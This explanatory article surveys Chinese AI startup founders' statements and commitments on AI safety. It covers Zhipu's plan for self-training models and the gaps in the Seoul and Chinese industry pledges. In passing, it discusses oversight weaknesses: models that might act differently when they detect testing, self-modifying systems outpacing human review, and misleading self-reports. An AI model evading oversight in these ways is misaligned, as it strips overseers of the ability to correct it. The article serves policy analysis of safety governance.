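# Chinese large-model startup founders on AI safety: statements, commitments and dialogues

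## The founders, their companies and the rules they work under

China's large-model startups train, or once trained, large language models, which are AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose and computer code. Seven of them rose to prominence in 2023: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek, 01.AI, Baichuan and StepFun. Some of their founders have since spoken often about whether the technology could end in disaster, and others hardly at all. Their views matter outside China too, because several of these companies now build models close to the world's best and let anyone download them.

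### The hundred-model war and what became of it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, Chinese internet giants, university laboratories and new companies were announcing their own models, and by August 2023 the Chinese press was calling the competition the "hundred-model war", though the number was loose. The phrase appears in a headline from that month in *百川智能*, a running file on Baichuan kept by the technology site DoNews. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, recalled at a summit in January 2026 that when the company released its chat service around August or September 2023, a dozen big models were already on the market, and that none of them drew the users people had expected. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* has the transcript.

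Investors and journalists compared the startups by the size of their models and the speed of their fundraising, and asked which would become "China's OpenAI". *无人再议AI六小龙*, an August 2026 overview from the business outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), argues that the comparison no longer makes sense because the companies have diverged so much. The overview covers six of the seven startups. DeepSeek, which grew out of its founder's hedge fund, was never counted in that group, though its cheap and capable models did a lot to push the six in different directions.

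In the table, "frontier models" means general-purpose models that compete with the most capable in the world.

| Company | Who leads it | Founded | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist; Zhang Peng, chief executive | 2019 | Listed in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026; trains frontier models |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder and chief executive | 2021 | Listed in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026; trains frontier models |
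| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive | 2023 | Preparing to list; trains frontier models (Kimi) |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive | 2023 | Unlisted at mid-year; trains frontier models |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, founder; Yin Qi, chairman since January 2026 | 2023 | Preparing to list; trains general models and sells a phone built around them |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan, founder and chief executive | 2023 | Trains medical models only |
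| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee, founder and chief executive | 2023 | Adapts other companies' models for business and government clients |

The companies in the last two rows still describe themselves as AI companies and release what they call models, but 01.AI has given up pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from raw data. Most of its pretraining staff moved to Alibaba, in January 2025 according to the business site Huxiu (虎嗅, *曾经最像“中国OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱*, 2026), or at the end of 2024 according to 钛媒体. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* that the company now fine-tunes open models trained by others and wraps them in data software. Lee told 宋 (2026), in *对话李开复*, that pretraining was a business question of how much money it would take to come first and how likely that was.

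Baichuan still trains large models, but it dropped general-purpose ones in the spring of 2025. Its Baichuan-M4, built with a team from Tsinghua University, came first on a set of medical benchmarks in June 2026, ahead of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (可, 2026). At the end of November, the company signed a deal to run M4 on a provincial health platform in Shandong, according to *百川M4接入山东省级医疗AI平台完成私有化部署* (钛媒体). Wang and Lee were trying to build the most general models they could when they made their remarks in 2023 and 2024. They were no longer doing so when they made their more recent remarks, so readers can infer less from those about how a frontier developer will behave.

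The other five are still competing to build leading models, with varying success. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark (Shen, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, 2026). The company raised about US$5 billion in September for its next models (TechNode, *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models*, 2026) and had reached GLM-5.4 by November (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a worldwide coding leaderboard in July, above every closed model. StepFun differs from the others in its phone business. It supplies models for more than 42 million phones made by other companies, and in October it released its own phone at 3,999 yuan while continuing to fund its next round of training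 (虎嗅, *阶跃星辰*, 2026).

Zhipu also has two people who speak on safety, and English-language coverage can confuse them. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, founded the company and writes its long-range research agenda. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, has usually spoken about its public commitments. Headlines about "Zhipu's founder" on AGI normally refer to Tang. StepFun has a similar division of labour, though it is newer and so far less important for AI safety. Jiang runs research and daily operations, while Yin handles strategy, fundraising and the phone.

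### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at that work. People fear that either could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct.

The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this was a safe reading in a 2017 government document but no longer is. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, as something to "explore". Founders also add their own conditions to the term. Yan of MiniMax holds that AGI is inherently multimodal, meaning that it must handle images and sound as well as text. Zhang of Zhipu describes a brain that gets hands and feet, acts on the physical world and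 learns from the results. A founder who defines AGI that way can sincerely call it distant while their company builds a system that an American laboratory would consider most of the way to AGI.

A company publishes open weights when it releases a model's trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. This greatly benefits other developers, but the company cannot recall the model, and anyone who downloads it can try to train away its safeguards. A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which dangers it tests for, which levels of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model reaches them.

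### The registration regime

A Chinese company must register a chatbot or image generator with the government before opening it to the public. This requirement comes from the interim measures on generative AI services, which regulators issued in July 2023, during the "hundred-model war" among Chinese AI companies. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that specialises in AI safety, writes in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the process resembles a licensing regime, and the steps it describes support that comparison.

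The developer must first assess the model's safety, which includes running it against a bank of test questions. Those questions follow a technical document that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in February 2024. The developer must also give the cyberspace regulators access to the model before launch so that they can check its performance themselves. Both the provincial and national authorities must then approve it. From the start of the regime in 2023 to the end of 2024, 302 systems completed the process, 238 of them in 2024.

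The TC260 document mainly covers content that violates "core socialist values" (the Communist Party's official list of public virtues), discriminatory content and commercial violations. It also mentions longer-term risks, including deceptive behaviour, self-replication and misuse in cyberattacks, but Concordia AI describes the registration tests as being about content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The regime is demanding, but it is not aimed at loss of control. Registration shows that a model gives acceptable answers to the regulator's questions. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would help someone make a pathogen or behave differently when it detects a test.

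Companies must register a model only when they release it, so a model kept for a company's own engineers does not have to be registered, however capable it is. This rule makes more sense as a response to offensive chatbots than to AI systems that help build their own successors, because that building happens inside the company before any launch.

Chinese authorities have addressed the larger dangers, but not yet in binding rules. In September 2024 TC260 published a governance framework that discusses biological and cyber misuse and loss of control, but it is not even a formal standard. The State Council's plan for 2024 listed a national AI law as "under preparation", and that July an official in the legislature signalled a slow, piecemeal approach. There are also voluntary pledges, such as the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the Chinese industry alliance's commitments that December. All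 seven founders have to file the same registration paperwork, however worried they are about AI, so registration is not evidence of a founder's attitude.

### How to read what founders say

Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, and 钛媒体 observes that in good times investors pay a premium for the distant promise of AGI. A founder in that position has a reason to talk about AGI whether or not it is near. Zhipu was about to go public when Zhang Peng described the brain with hands and feet, and Qian concedes that sceptics may call it hype. Qian's answer is that academics and state-linked scientists with no company to take public describe much the same path. That is a fair defence of the technical vision, but it gives less support to any single founder's statement about timing or danger.

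Zhipu has also had to consider its share price since it listed in January 2026, and its internal letters are now, in effect, letters to shareholders. In July, Tang wrote to staff that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercialisation, with "extreme safety governance" among four technical priorities, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). The same day, Jiang's *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (2026) covered the company's AGI ambitions as market news.

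Warnings about AI can also push share prices down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, published a blog post calling for slower growth in AI capabilities. Two days later the business publication Caixin (财新) reported in *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) that chip and AI shares had fallen around the world, and blamed alarm over such calls from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Analysts at Bernstein thought the worry was overdone because slowing down is not the same as pausing. Still, an executive at Zhipu or MiniMax who saw that week's prices would have learned that speaking openly about risk can hurt share prices. Moonshot and StepFun, which are preparing to list, have much the same reason to be careful about what they say.

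The state approves each public model and also has business ties to some of the companies. 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reported that the investors in StepFun's May 2026 round included Hong Kong's government-owned investment corporation. 01.AI sells to governments, and Baichuan's Shandong deal is with a national supercomputing centre. These ties do not mean that officials dictate what founders say about risk, but Chinese leaders publicly support AI safety. The Party's Third Plenum in July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure it, and at Davos in January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to the brakes on a car. A founder who says in general terms that AI must be safe and under human control is therefore repeating government policy. The founder may well mean it, but the statement alone is poor evidence of what the founder believes.

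Founders' statements are better evidence of conviction when they go against government policy. In July 2026 Tang argued that security comes from openness and not from barriers. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) points out that Beijing was then weighing limits on overseas access to China's best open models. Making the argument at that time took some nerve, but it was also what a company with customers abroad would want to be true, so even here conviction and interest are hard to separate.

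Chinese has one everyday word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security", and official English translations have switched between the two. A founder quoted in English on "AI security" may have been talking about hackers, banned content or loss of control, and often only the surrounding sentences show which was meant.

Companies can also adopt a practice well before they adopt the term for it. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Many in Silicon Valley would see that as an early step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the systems and methods that produce their successors. MiniMax did not use the term. Qian doubts that it was hiding anything, because the company was automating its engineering, as everyone is, and had no reason to describe this using an American theory.

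Some founders say little or nothing about AI safety, and their silence is not evidence of what they think. Chinese executives speak in a country that limits public criticism of government policy, and they all know the case of Jack Ma. Ma attacked financial regulators in a speech in October 2020, and within two weeks the authorities halted the stock-market debut of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. A founder who has never mentioned loss of control may think the idea is nonsense, may worry about it constantly but see no gain in saying so, or may have discussed it in a Chinese interview that nobody translated.

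## What the founders have said about the risks of AGI

Tang Jie of Zhipu expects superintelligence, thinks it could be dangerous, and wants to build it while studying how to control it. He also thinks open models are safer than closed ones. Other founders also favor open weights but give different reasons. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has argued that fear should not stop the work. The views of the remaining founders are harder to establish.

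### Tang Jie's "Touch High" letter

On 11 July 2026 Tang sent Zhipu's staff a letter titled 巨浪已来 ("The great wave is here"), which the technology site 36氪 published in full the next day. Two days before the letter, Zhipu had announced a sale of new shares to raise about HK$31.4 billion. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) describes the letter as, in effect, Tang's account of where that money would go.

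Tang defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, and the only test he accepts is whether a system can create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Most people would call such a system superintelligent. He expects AI to go on to learn what "I" means, then to touch on human emotion and eventually consciousness, and he calls this process irreversible.

He also borrows an argument from a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, that superintelligence could arise without any single model becoming smarter than people. If the number of AGI systems grew tenfold each year, there could be 100 million after five years. They would share one underlying model, think far faster than people and copy each other's experience effortlessly, so together they would amount to a superintelligence.

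Tang's response is the two-year "Touch High" (摸高) plan. It has four priorities, which he calls engines:

- **Long tasks.** A model would work on one project for weeks, months or years and remember what it had learned. Tang's example is the design of a new cancer drug, which the model would break into thousands of smaller jobs.
- **Autonomous agent systems.** Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. Tang wants thousands of them, with different skills, to debate, check each other's code and allocate resources among themselves. He expects this to lead to companies with no human workers.
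- **Full self-training.** Models would produce their own training data, partly by competing against each other, and would rewrite their own code.
- **Extreme safety governance.** Tang tells his staff that this is the engine he most wants to stress.

According to 字母榜, a company pursuing the other three would need the fourth because, whereas a chatbot's mistake produces one bad answer, a system that works unsupervised for weeks can keep acting on its mistake, and a large group of agents can reinforce it.

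Tang's two technical promises about safety are to reject patches attached to the outside of a finished model, and to have Zhipu write human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's value function as basic axioms. Roughly, that means building them into what the model learns to treat as good. He gives no method for doing this, and it would be very hard. Ethics, norms and law often disagree. Tang adds in the same passage that AI must serve both human welfare and national strategy, but he does not explain which should take priority when they conflict.

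Tang's other promise is to put 百亿级 resources into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the neurons inside a model produce its decisions. 百亿 means ten billion, but the suffix 级 ("on the scale of") is loose enough that a translator could also write "tens of billions". He named no currency, and "resources" could include computing time and salaries as well as cash. Ten billion yuan would be nearly fourteen times Zhipu's 2025 revenue, a large budget for a field in which most teams are small. He gave no breakdown or deadline, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether Zhipu has kept the promise.

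Tang insists that his urgency is justified. He points out that a leading foreign developer had held back its best model because of the risks, and concludes that work on superintelligence and work on aligning it with human intentions "must advance in step". He also makes the practical argument that once a technology can change the course of civilisation, society will allow it to exist only if it is safe. A founder could accept that argument purely out of self-interest, so the company is more likely to stand by it if attitudes there change.

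### Code that rewrites itself

Tang wants Zhipu's systems to rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox, so that their evolution can escape the physical limits of human engineers. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, a sensible precaution that limits the damage a half-tested program can do. However, the new version is only useful once it leaves the sandbox, and by then the engineers need to know what has changed. If the system improves itself faster than engineers can work, they will not be able to read every change. They would need interpretability tools to do much of the checking, and developing those tools is one of the things Tang proposes to spend the ten billion on.

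The plan is therefore safe only if Zhipu pauses self-training whenever interpretability falls behind. Tang wrote that the two must advance together, but he set no point at which Zhipu would stop self-training if they did not. He also wrote that speed matters most in the era of large models, and that not reaching the summit would be failure. The letter gives an engineer more reason to go ahead than to wait for a safety result. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has signed the Superintelligence Statement, an international call for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, which Tang calls inevitable.

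Tang had been much less cautious on 10 January, two days after Zhipu listed, when he spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that the company hosted with Tsinghua University. In the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that computers could reach superintelligence by combining greater memory, more complex programs and faster search than people can manage. He also thought self-awareness in machines was possible and worth exploring. By this he partly meant that a model should be able to explain why it produced something and what its goals were. Such explanations would be useful for safety if they were true, but a model's account of itself may be wrong or misleading. Interpretability is more promising because researchers can check that account against what happens inside the model.

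Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models and is not one of the seven founders, gave the most direct warning in the panel discussion that followed. In the transcript Geopolitechs published, Lin worries more about models doing the wrong thing once they can decide for themselves when to act than about them saying the wrong thing.

In June, after the summit, Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Mythos was so capable at cyberattacks that it pushed the White House into something close to a licensing system. In his letter a few weeks later, Tang treated the delayed release of a leading foreign model as a warning.

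### The "smallest loop"

In September Tang gave an example of self-improvement. Zhipu needed to run a model called GLM-5.3-Flash on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, whose software was immature and whose documentation often left engineers guessing. An agent driven by another model, GLM-5.3, did most of the work. It raised throughput, the whole system's output in a given time, 3.2 times in two weeks, according to 第一财经. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) reported that Zhipu's own blog put the result at three times the starting level.

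Tang's team found that the agent usually got stuck because it did not know why performance had fallen, and rarely because it could not write code. A full test took hours and might show only that throughput was down by 20%, without indicating the cause. The engineers therefore built quick, lightweight checks that the agent could run itself to see whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option worked best under which conditions. With these checks, the agent traced one fault across two programming languages and cut a data transfer's share of running time from more than 30% to less than 1%, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

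This is impressive engineering, but the term "self-improvement" overstates it. GLM-5.3 improved the system that runs a different model in the same family, and neither model became more intelligent. Tang acknowledged that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but wrote that "the smallest loop" already existed, in which a model improves a system and the system then serves the model. People still set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every high-risk change.

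Such human review is a real safeguard, although much depends on who decides which changes count as high-risk. It will also be harder to sustain as the loop grows. Tang pointed out that each task an agent completes can become a training exercise for its successors. When Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan in September, it set aside 60% for recursive self-improvement. It plans to train each new GLM model in environments that the previous one helped to build. Models will also generate and check much of the training data, with people reviewing samples. Sampling can catch common errors, but it is a poor way to catch rare, serious ones.

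Sixty per cent of that sum is about 20 billion yuan. Tang never gave a currency for the July interpretability figure, but if he meant ten billion yuan, Zhipu would be spending twice as much on self-improvement from a single fundraising as it had promised for understanding its models. This rough comparison suggests that self-improvement is likely to move faster than interpretability.

By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). The same month, jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tang seems to see the oversight risks as a problem to solve along the way rather than a reason to slow down.

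Few Chinese executives were discussing this a year earlier. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described China's leading AI companies as only beginning to broach the subject. Qian argues that Chinese scientists generally imagine self-improvement differently from people in Silicon Valley, who tend to picture AI rapidly building better AI in software alone. Tang does not fit this generalisation well. In his letter, he describes models that write their own code, clean their own data and train themselves, and he suspects that foreign companies want clusters of a million chips or more for exactly this purpose.

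### The case for open weights

Tang argues in the July letter that real safety comes from building, sharing and supervising in the open. He uses the word 安全, which can mean either safety or security, so he may mean both. Zhipu had just released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download the model, alter it and sell products based on it.

Tang's safety argument is that outsiders who can examine a model will find faults its developer missed. This is plausible, and open weights do help researchers who study how models work internally. But outsiders see only the model that Zhipu releases. They cannot watch a self-training system inside the company, where loss of control might begin, so openness protects people least from the danger that Tang's research plan creates. Tang also did not say whether Zhipu would publish the weights of a model as dangerous as the foreign one whose delayed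 release he took as a warning.

Tang also objects to concentrated power, writing that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few people or be something that a few people's rules can take away at any time. That might persuade a customer outside the United States who has no view on loss of control. Free weights are also good for business, because they bring in developers, some of whom will pay for Zhipu's other products. By March 2026, Zhipu's platform for selling access to its models was bringing in 1.7 billion yuan a year, sixty times as much as a year before. On the day it released GLM-5.2, the company also launched a coding tool that works only with that model.

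Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, made the argument about power far more fiercely in a September 2026 post on his personal blog. He wrote that AI could lead either to shared abundance or to a world in which a few companies keep the best systems for themselves. He wanted frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He also admitted that he was helping to build software that would soon do his job, and said he continued because other companies would build it anyway. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) found strong support for him among Chinese technologists. DeepSeek neither backed the post nor asked him to remove it, so it would be wrong to treat Liu's views as those of the founder, Liang Wenfeng.

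In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌, Liang said that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects a company only briefly, and that DeepSeek loses little by publishing its work. He saw open source as more cultural than commercial, because it earns a company respect and helps it attract talented people. These are good reasons for a laboratory to publish its models, but none of them concerns whether the models are dangerous.

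Shortly before Tang's letter, Yan Junjie of MiniMax told staff that he would put 1% of the company's shares, at his own expense, into a fund for the open-source community. He also promised to give 4% to employees over four years and to take no pay until MiniMax achieves AGI. MiniMax's share price was collapsing at the time, and he needed to keep the confidence of staff and investors. 字母榜 presents the promises as a bet on the company's long-term value and reports no safety argument for the fund. Giving up his pay is good evidence that Yan believes in AGI, but little evidence of whether he fears it.

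Yang Zhilin gave a speech on open-source AI at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event, on 25 March 2026. *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案* (李, 2026) reports that he described building large models as turning energy into intelligence and set out technical ways to do it more efficiently. According to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he also said that open models were becoming such a standard that chip makers often have to prove their hardware on them. This is an argument about influence, since a company whose model becomes the standard test for new chips has a strong position even though it gives the model away.

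### Yang Zhilin on fear

Yang came closer to discussing danger at AGI-Next in January, where he ended a very technical talk by explaining why people should keep developing AGI. He said that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that people must not let fear stop progress.

The remark calls for caution because ChinaTalk summarised Yang's talk instead of translating it, and Yang was quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's own model. He evidently liked the answer enough to repeat it to his peers, so he was probably happy to be associated with the view. According to the answer, there is something to be afraid of, but the fear is presented as an obstacle, with no mention of a particular danger or what Moonshot might do about it.

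Yang also leaves out the most important alternative, which is to delay AGI until researchers can control it. Someone who wants that delay might even agree with him about the benefits. His reply works against people who want a permanent ban, but it does not show that Moonshot should build AGI this year rather than wait.

### Founders who are harder to place

Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI appears to think powerful AI is fairly close. Fudan University's summary of a public dialogue between Lee and Professor Jiang Changjian includes a forecast that AI able to complete 90% of human tasks will appear within two to three years. The summary attributes this forecast to the conversation as a whole, so it may not be Lee's exact view. Most of the practical advice in the summary is about business, such as where startups can still compete, and about the skills young people will need. This suggests that Lee is more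 concerned with how people will work alongside AI than with whether they will lose control of it, but a single event is weak evidence of his priorities.

Liang's company, DeepSeek, expects AGI soon. In a June 2026 recruitment notice, it told applicants that humanity was on the eve of AGI and invited them to watch a new era begin. Nobody would expect a recruitment notice to dwell on catastrophe. Channing Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that DeepSeek also reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If so, people inside the company take the subject more seriously than its public statements suggest.

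Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, thinks Chinese developers have a more immediate worry than a catastrophe caused by AGI, which may never happen. A model that produces politically sensitive content can get its developer into trouble with regulators now. Executives trying to keep their companies alive will spend more time on that problem.

Another explanation comes from Jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and suspects that this shapes how they think about risk. That would explain the cheerful tone of DeepSeek's recruitment notice and of Yan's promise to his staff, since a machine that only matches people sounds more like a valuable product than a threat. It does not explain Tang's view, since he wrote at length about superintelligence and still wants to build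 it.

Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan and Jiang Daxin of StepFun cannot be placed in any of these camps with confidence. It is uncertain whether they, Liang or Yan have taken a clear public position on loss of control.

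## Safety pledges and dialogues: who signed and who took part

Zhipu and its leaders have signed more safety documents than any of the other six startups, and Moonshot and Baichuan appear to have signed none. Companies signed the first two documents in the table, the Seoul commitments and the commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), and individuals signed the rest. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on a joint text. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 is an open letter.

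| Company | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments | IDAIS statements | Superintelligence Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Signed, May 2024 | Signed, December 2024 | Zhang Peng (Beijing, 2024); Tang Jie (Venice, 2024) | Zhang Peng signed |
| MiniMax | Signed, February 2025 | Signed, December 2024 | None | Unclear |
| 01.AI | Signed, February 2025 | Signed, December 2024 | None | Unclear |
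| DeepSeek | No | Signed, December 2024 | None | No company leader signed |
| StepFun | No | No | Zhu Yibo, co-founder (Shanghai, 2025) | Unclear |
| Moonshot | No | No | None | Unclear |
| Baichuan | No | No | None | Unclear |

The AIIA column runs to January 2026, and the IDAIS column covers the first four of the five meetings. An executive's signature on a statement does not commit the company, and a company's signature is weak evidence of what its founder thinks.

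### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

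In the framework, the company must state what level of severe risk it would find intolerable, how it chose that level and what situations would exceed it. It must check its models against that level before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a model reaches the level, the company may continue only if it judges that safeguards will bring the risk back down. If no safeguards can do that, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

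The promise not to *develop* such a model goes further than China's registration requirement, because it also covers models that a company never releases. Tang's July 2026 plan for self-training models set no point at which Zhipu would stop, although the company had promised two years earlier to set one.

The commitments also have large gaps. They are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. They apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this excludes any company whose best model is slightly worse than the leader's, so a Chinese startup would have promised nothing while it trailed the American laboratories. That is very unlikely to be the intended meaning, since Samsung and IBM were allowed to sign, but a company could use it to avoid its commitments.

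Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). Singer does not think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, commented in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). He said that AGI could transform many parts of life and that developers had to prioritise safety measures that align AI with human values. He did not mention thresholds or halting development, and neither did any of the executives from the other signatory companies.

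On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government added four companies to the list of signatories. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and the Californian startup Magic. This brought the total to 20, and the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records no later change. DeepSeek had still not signed in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which also reported that Zhipu had published a framework and was still putting it into practice.

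01.AI's signature is less significant than it looks because the company had largely stopped making frontier models by the time it signed. MiniMax still trains them, so keeping its promise could one day require sacrifices.

### What the Chinese commitments ask for

The AIIA published its own pledge in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, leads the alliance's work and drafted the text. There are six commitments, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives in full:

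1. **Risk management.** The company appoints someone to lead on safety, sets up a specialised team and defines "realistic" risk baselines. It manages risk from development through to deployment and takes suitable precautions when it releases open models.
2. **Testing.** Before releasing or updating a model, the company has experts attack it to find its weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming. For large models it concentrates on reasoning and decision-making, and on fields such as medicine, finance and law.
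3. **Data security.** The company guards against poisoned training data, encrypts operational data and stops models from leaking private information.
4. **Infrastructure security.** It regularly tries to break into its own systems and prepares a response to security incidents.
5. **Transparency.** It tells the public what a model can do, where it should be used, and what its limits and risks are.
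6. **Frontier research.** It studies the risks of newer technologies, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and shares its findings.

Seventeen companies signed initially, including four of the seven startups. Three of the four appear under legal names that a foreign reader could easily miss: MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu Technology, 01.AI as Beijing Zero One Everything, and DeepSeek as Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research. Five more companies had joined by July 2025, none of them one of the startups. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The total was still 22 in January 2026, when CAICT published its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun had therefore gone at least a year without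 signing.

Much of the text resembles the Seoul commitments, and Singer thinks the drafters took direct inspiration from them. The Chinese version has more detailed requirements for data and infrastructure. It also has a specific line on open-source releases, which suits an industry that releases many of its models openly. However, companies that sign must define a "risk baseline" but do not promise to stop if a model exceeds it, and the text does not specify any other response.

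Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Beijing had cracked down hard on technology companies during the pandemic and worried about the lasting effects. This is a reasonable guess, but the pressure cannot have been very strong, because MiniMax and 01.AI agreed to Seoul's red lines only weeks after signing the Chinese pledge. The government may have been unwilling to put such a promise in a national document but not have minded individual companies making it abroad.

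The Chinese pledge may have more force in China than its voluntary status suggests. Singer points out that working groups in the same alliance helped write an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that the groups' recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A startup that signs may be getting used to rules it expects to face anyway.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Western readers have misunderstood what the companies promised to test for. Ten of the first 17 signatories contributed to national standards that put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 risks. The standards also require red-teaming with at least 2,000 test questions. Alex Colville, who wrote the article, asked models from Zhipu and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur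 culture. Both gave a stock answer about the government's work for all ethnic groups and recommended no programmes.

That is good evidence that a signatory could describe political censorship as safety testing and believe it had kept its word. But the pledge covers more than censorship, since its sixth commitment is about agents and robots that people cannot control. The text does not require companies to report censorship testing separately from testing for such risks, so a founder can cite the pledge to a regulator in Beijing and to a safety researcher in London and mean different things by it.

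### A second round or a new text?

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state research institute jointly released a revised version called the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The Chinese security news site Secrss reproduced the announcement and both language versions in *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025).

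The first five commitments barely changed. The sixth is now to assess how people might abuse frontier AI and to prevent its misuse in high-risk situations. A new seventh is to take part in international discussions on safety and to help the public learn about AI. Concordia AI notes that the revision never defines frontier risks and that it dropped the original's references to agents and robots. Like the original, the revised text contains no promise to halt, and it is arguably weaker on loss of control, because the dropped references were the clearest sign that the pledge covered that danger.

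That month, 18 companies also disclosed what they had done to carry out the original six commitments, according to CAICT. The results appeared on a website as short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. A reader could learn from them that Chinese companies red-team their models, but could not compare DeepSeek with MiniMax.

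*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described the framework as a "second round of commitments" from which DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A reader commented under the article that this was highly misleading. The reader said that the framework was the alliance's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they were implementing the first pledge.

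The comment is probably right about DeepSeek but wrong about the framework, which is plainly written as a set of promises and lacks the schedule or task list of a work plan. But research institutions launched it, and the published text lists no signatories. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice, yet six months later it was still counting signatures only for the 2024 pledge. Most likely, CAICT updated the text without asking anyone to sign again. If so, DeepSeek did not refuse anything in July 2025, and its absence is no evidence that Liang Wenfeng had lost interest in safety.

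### The scientists' dialogues

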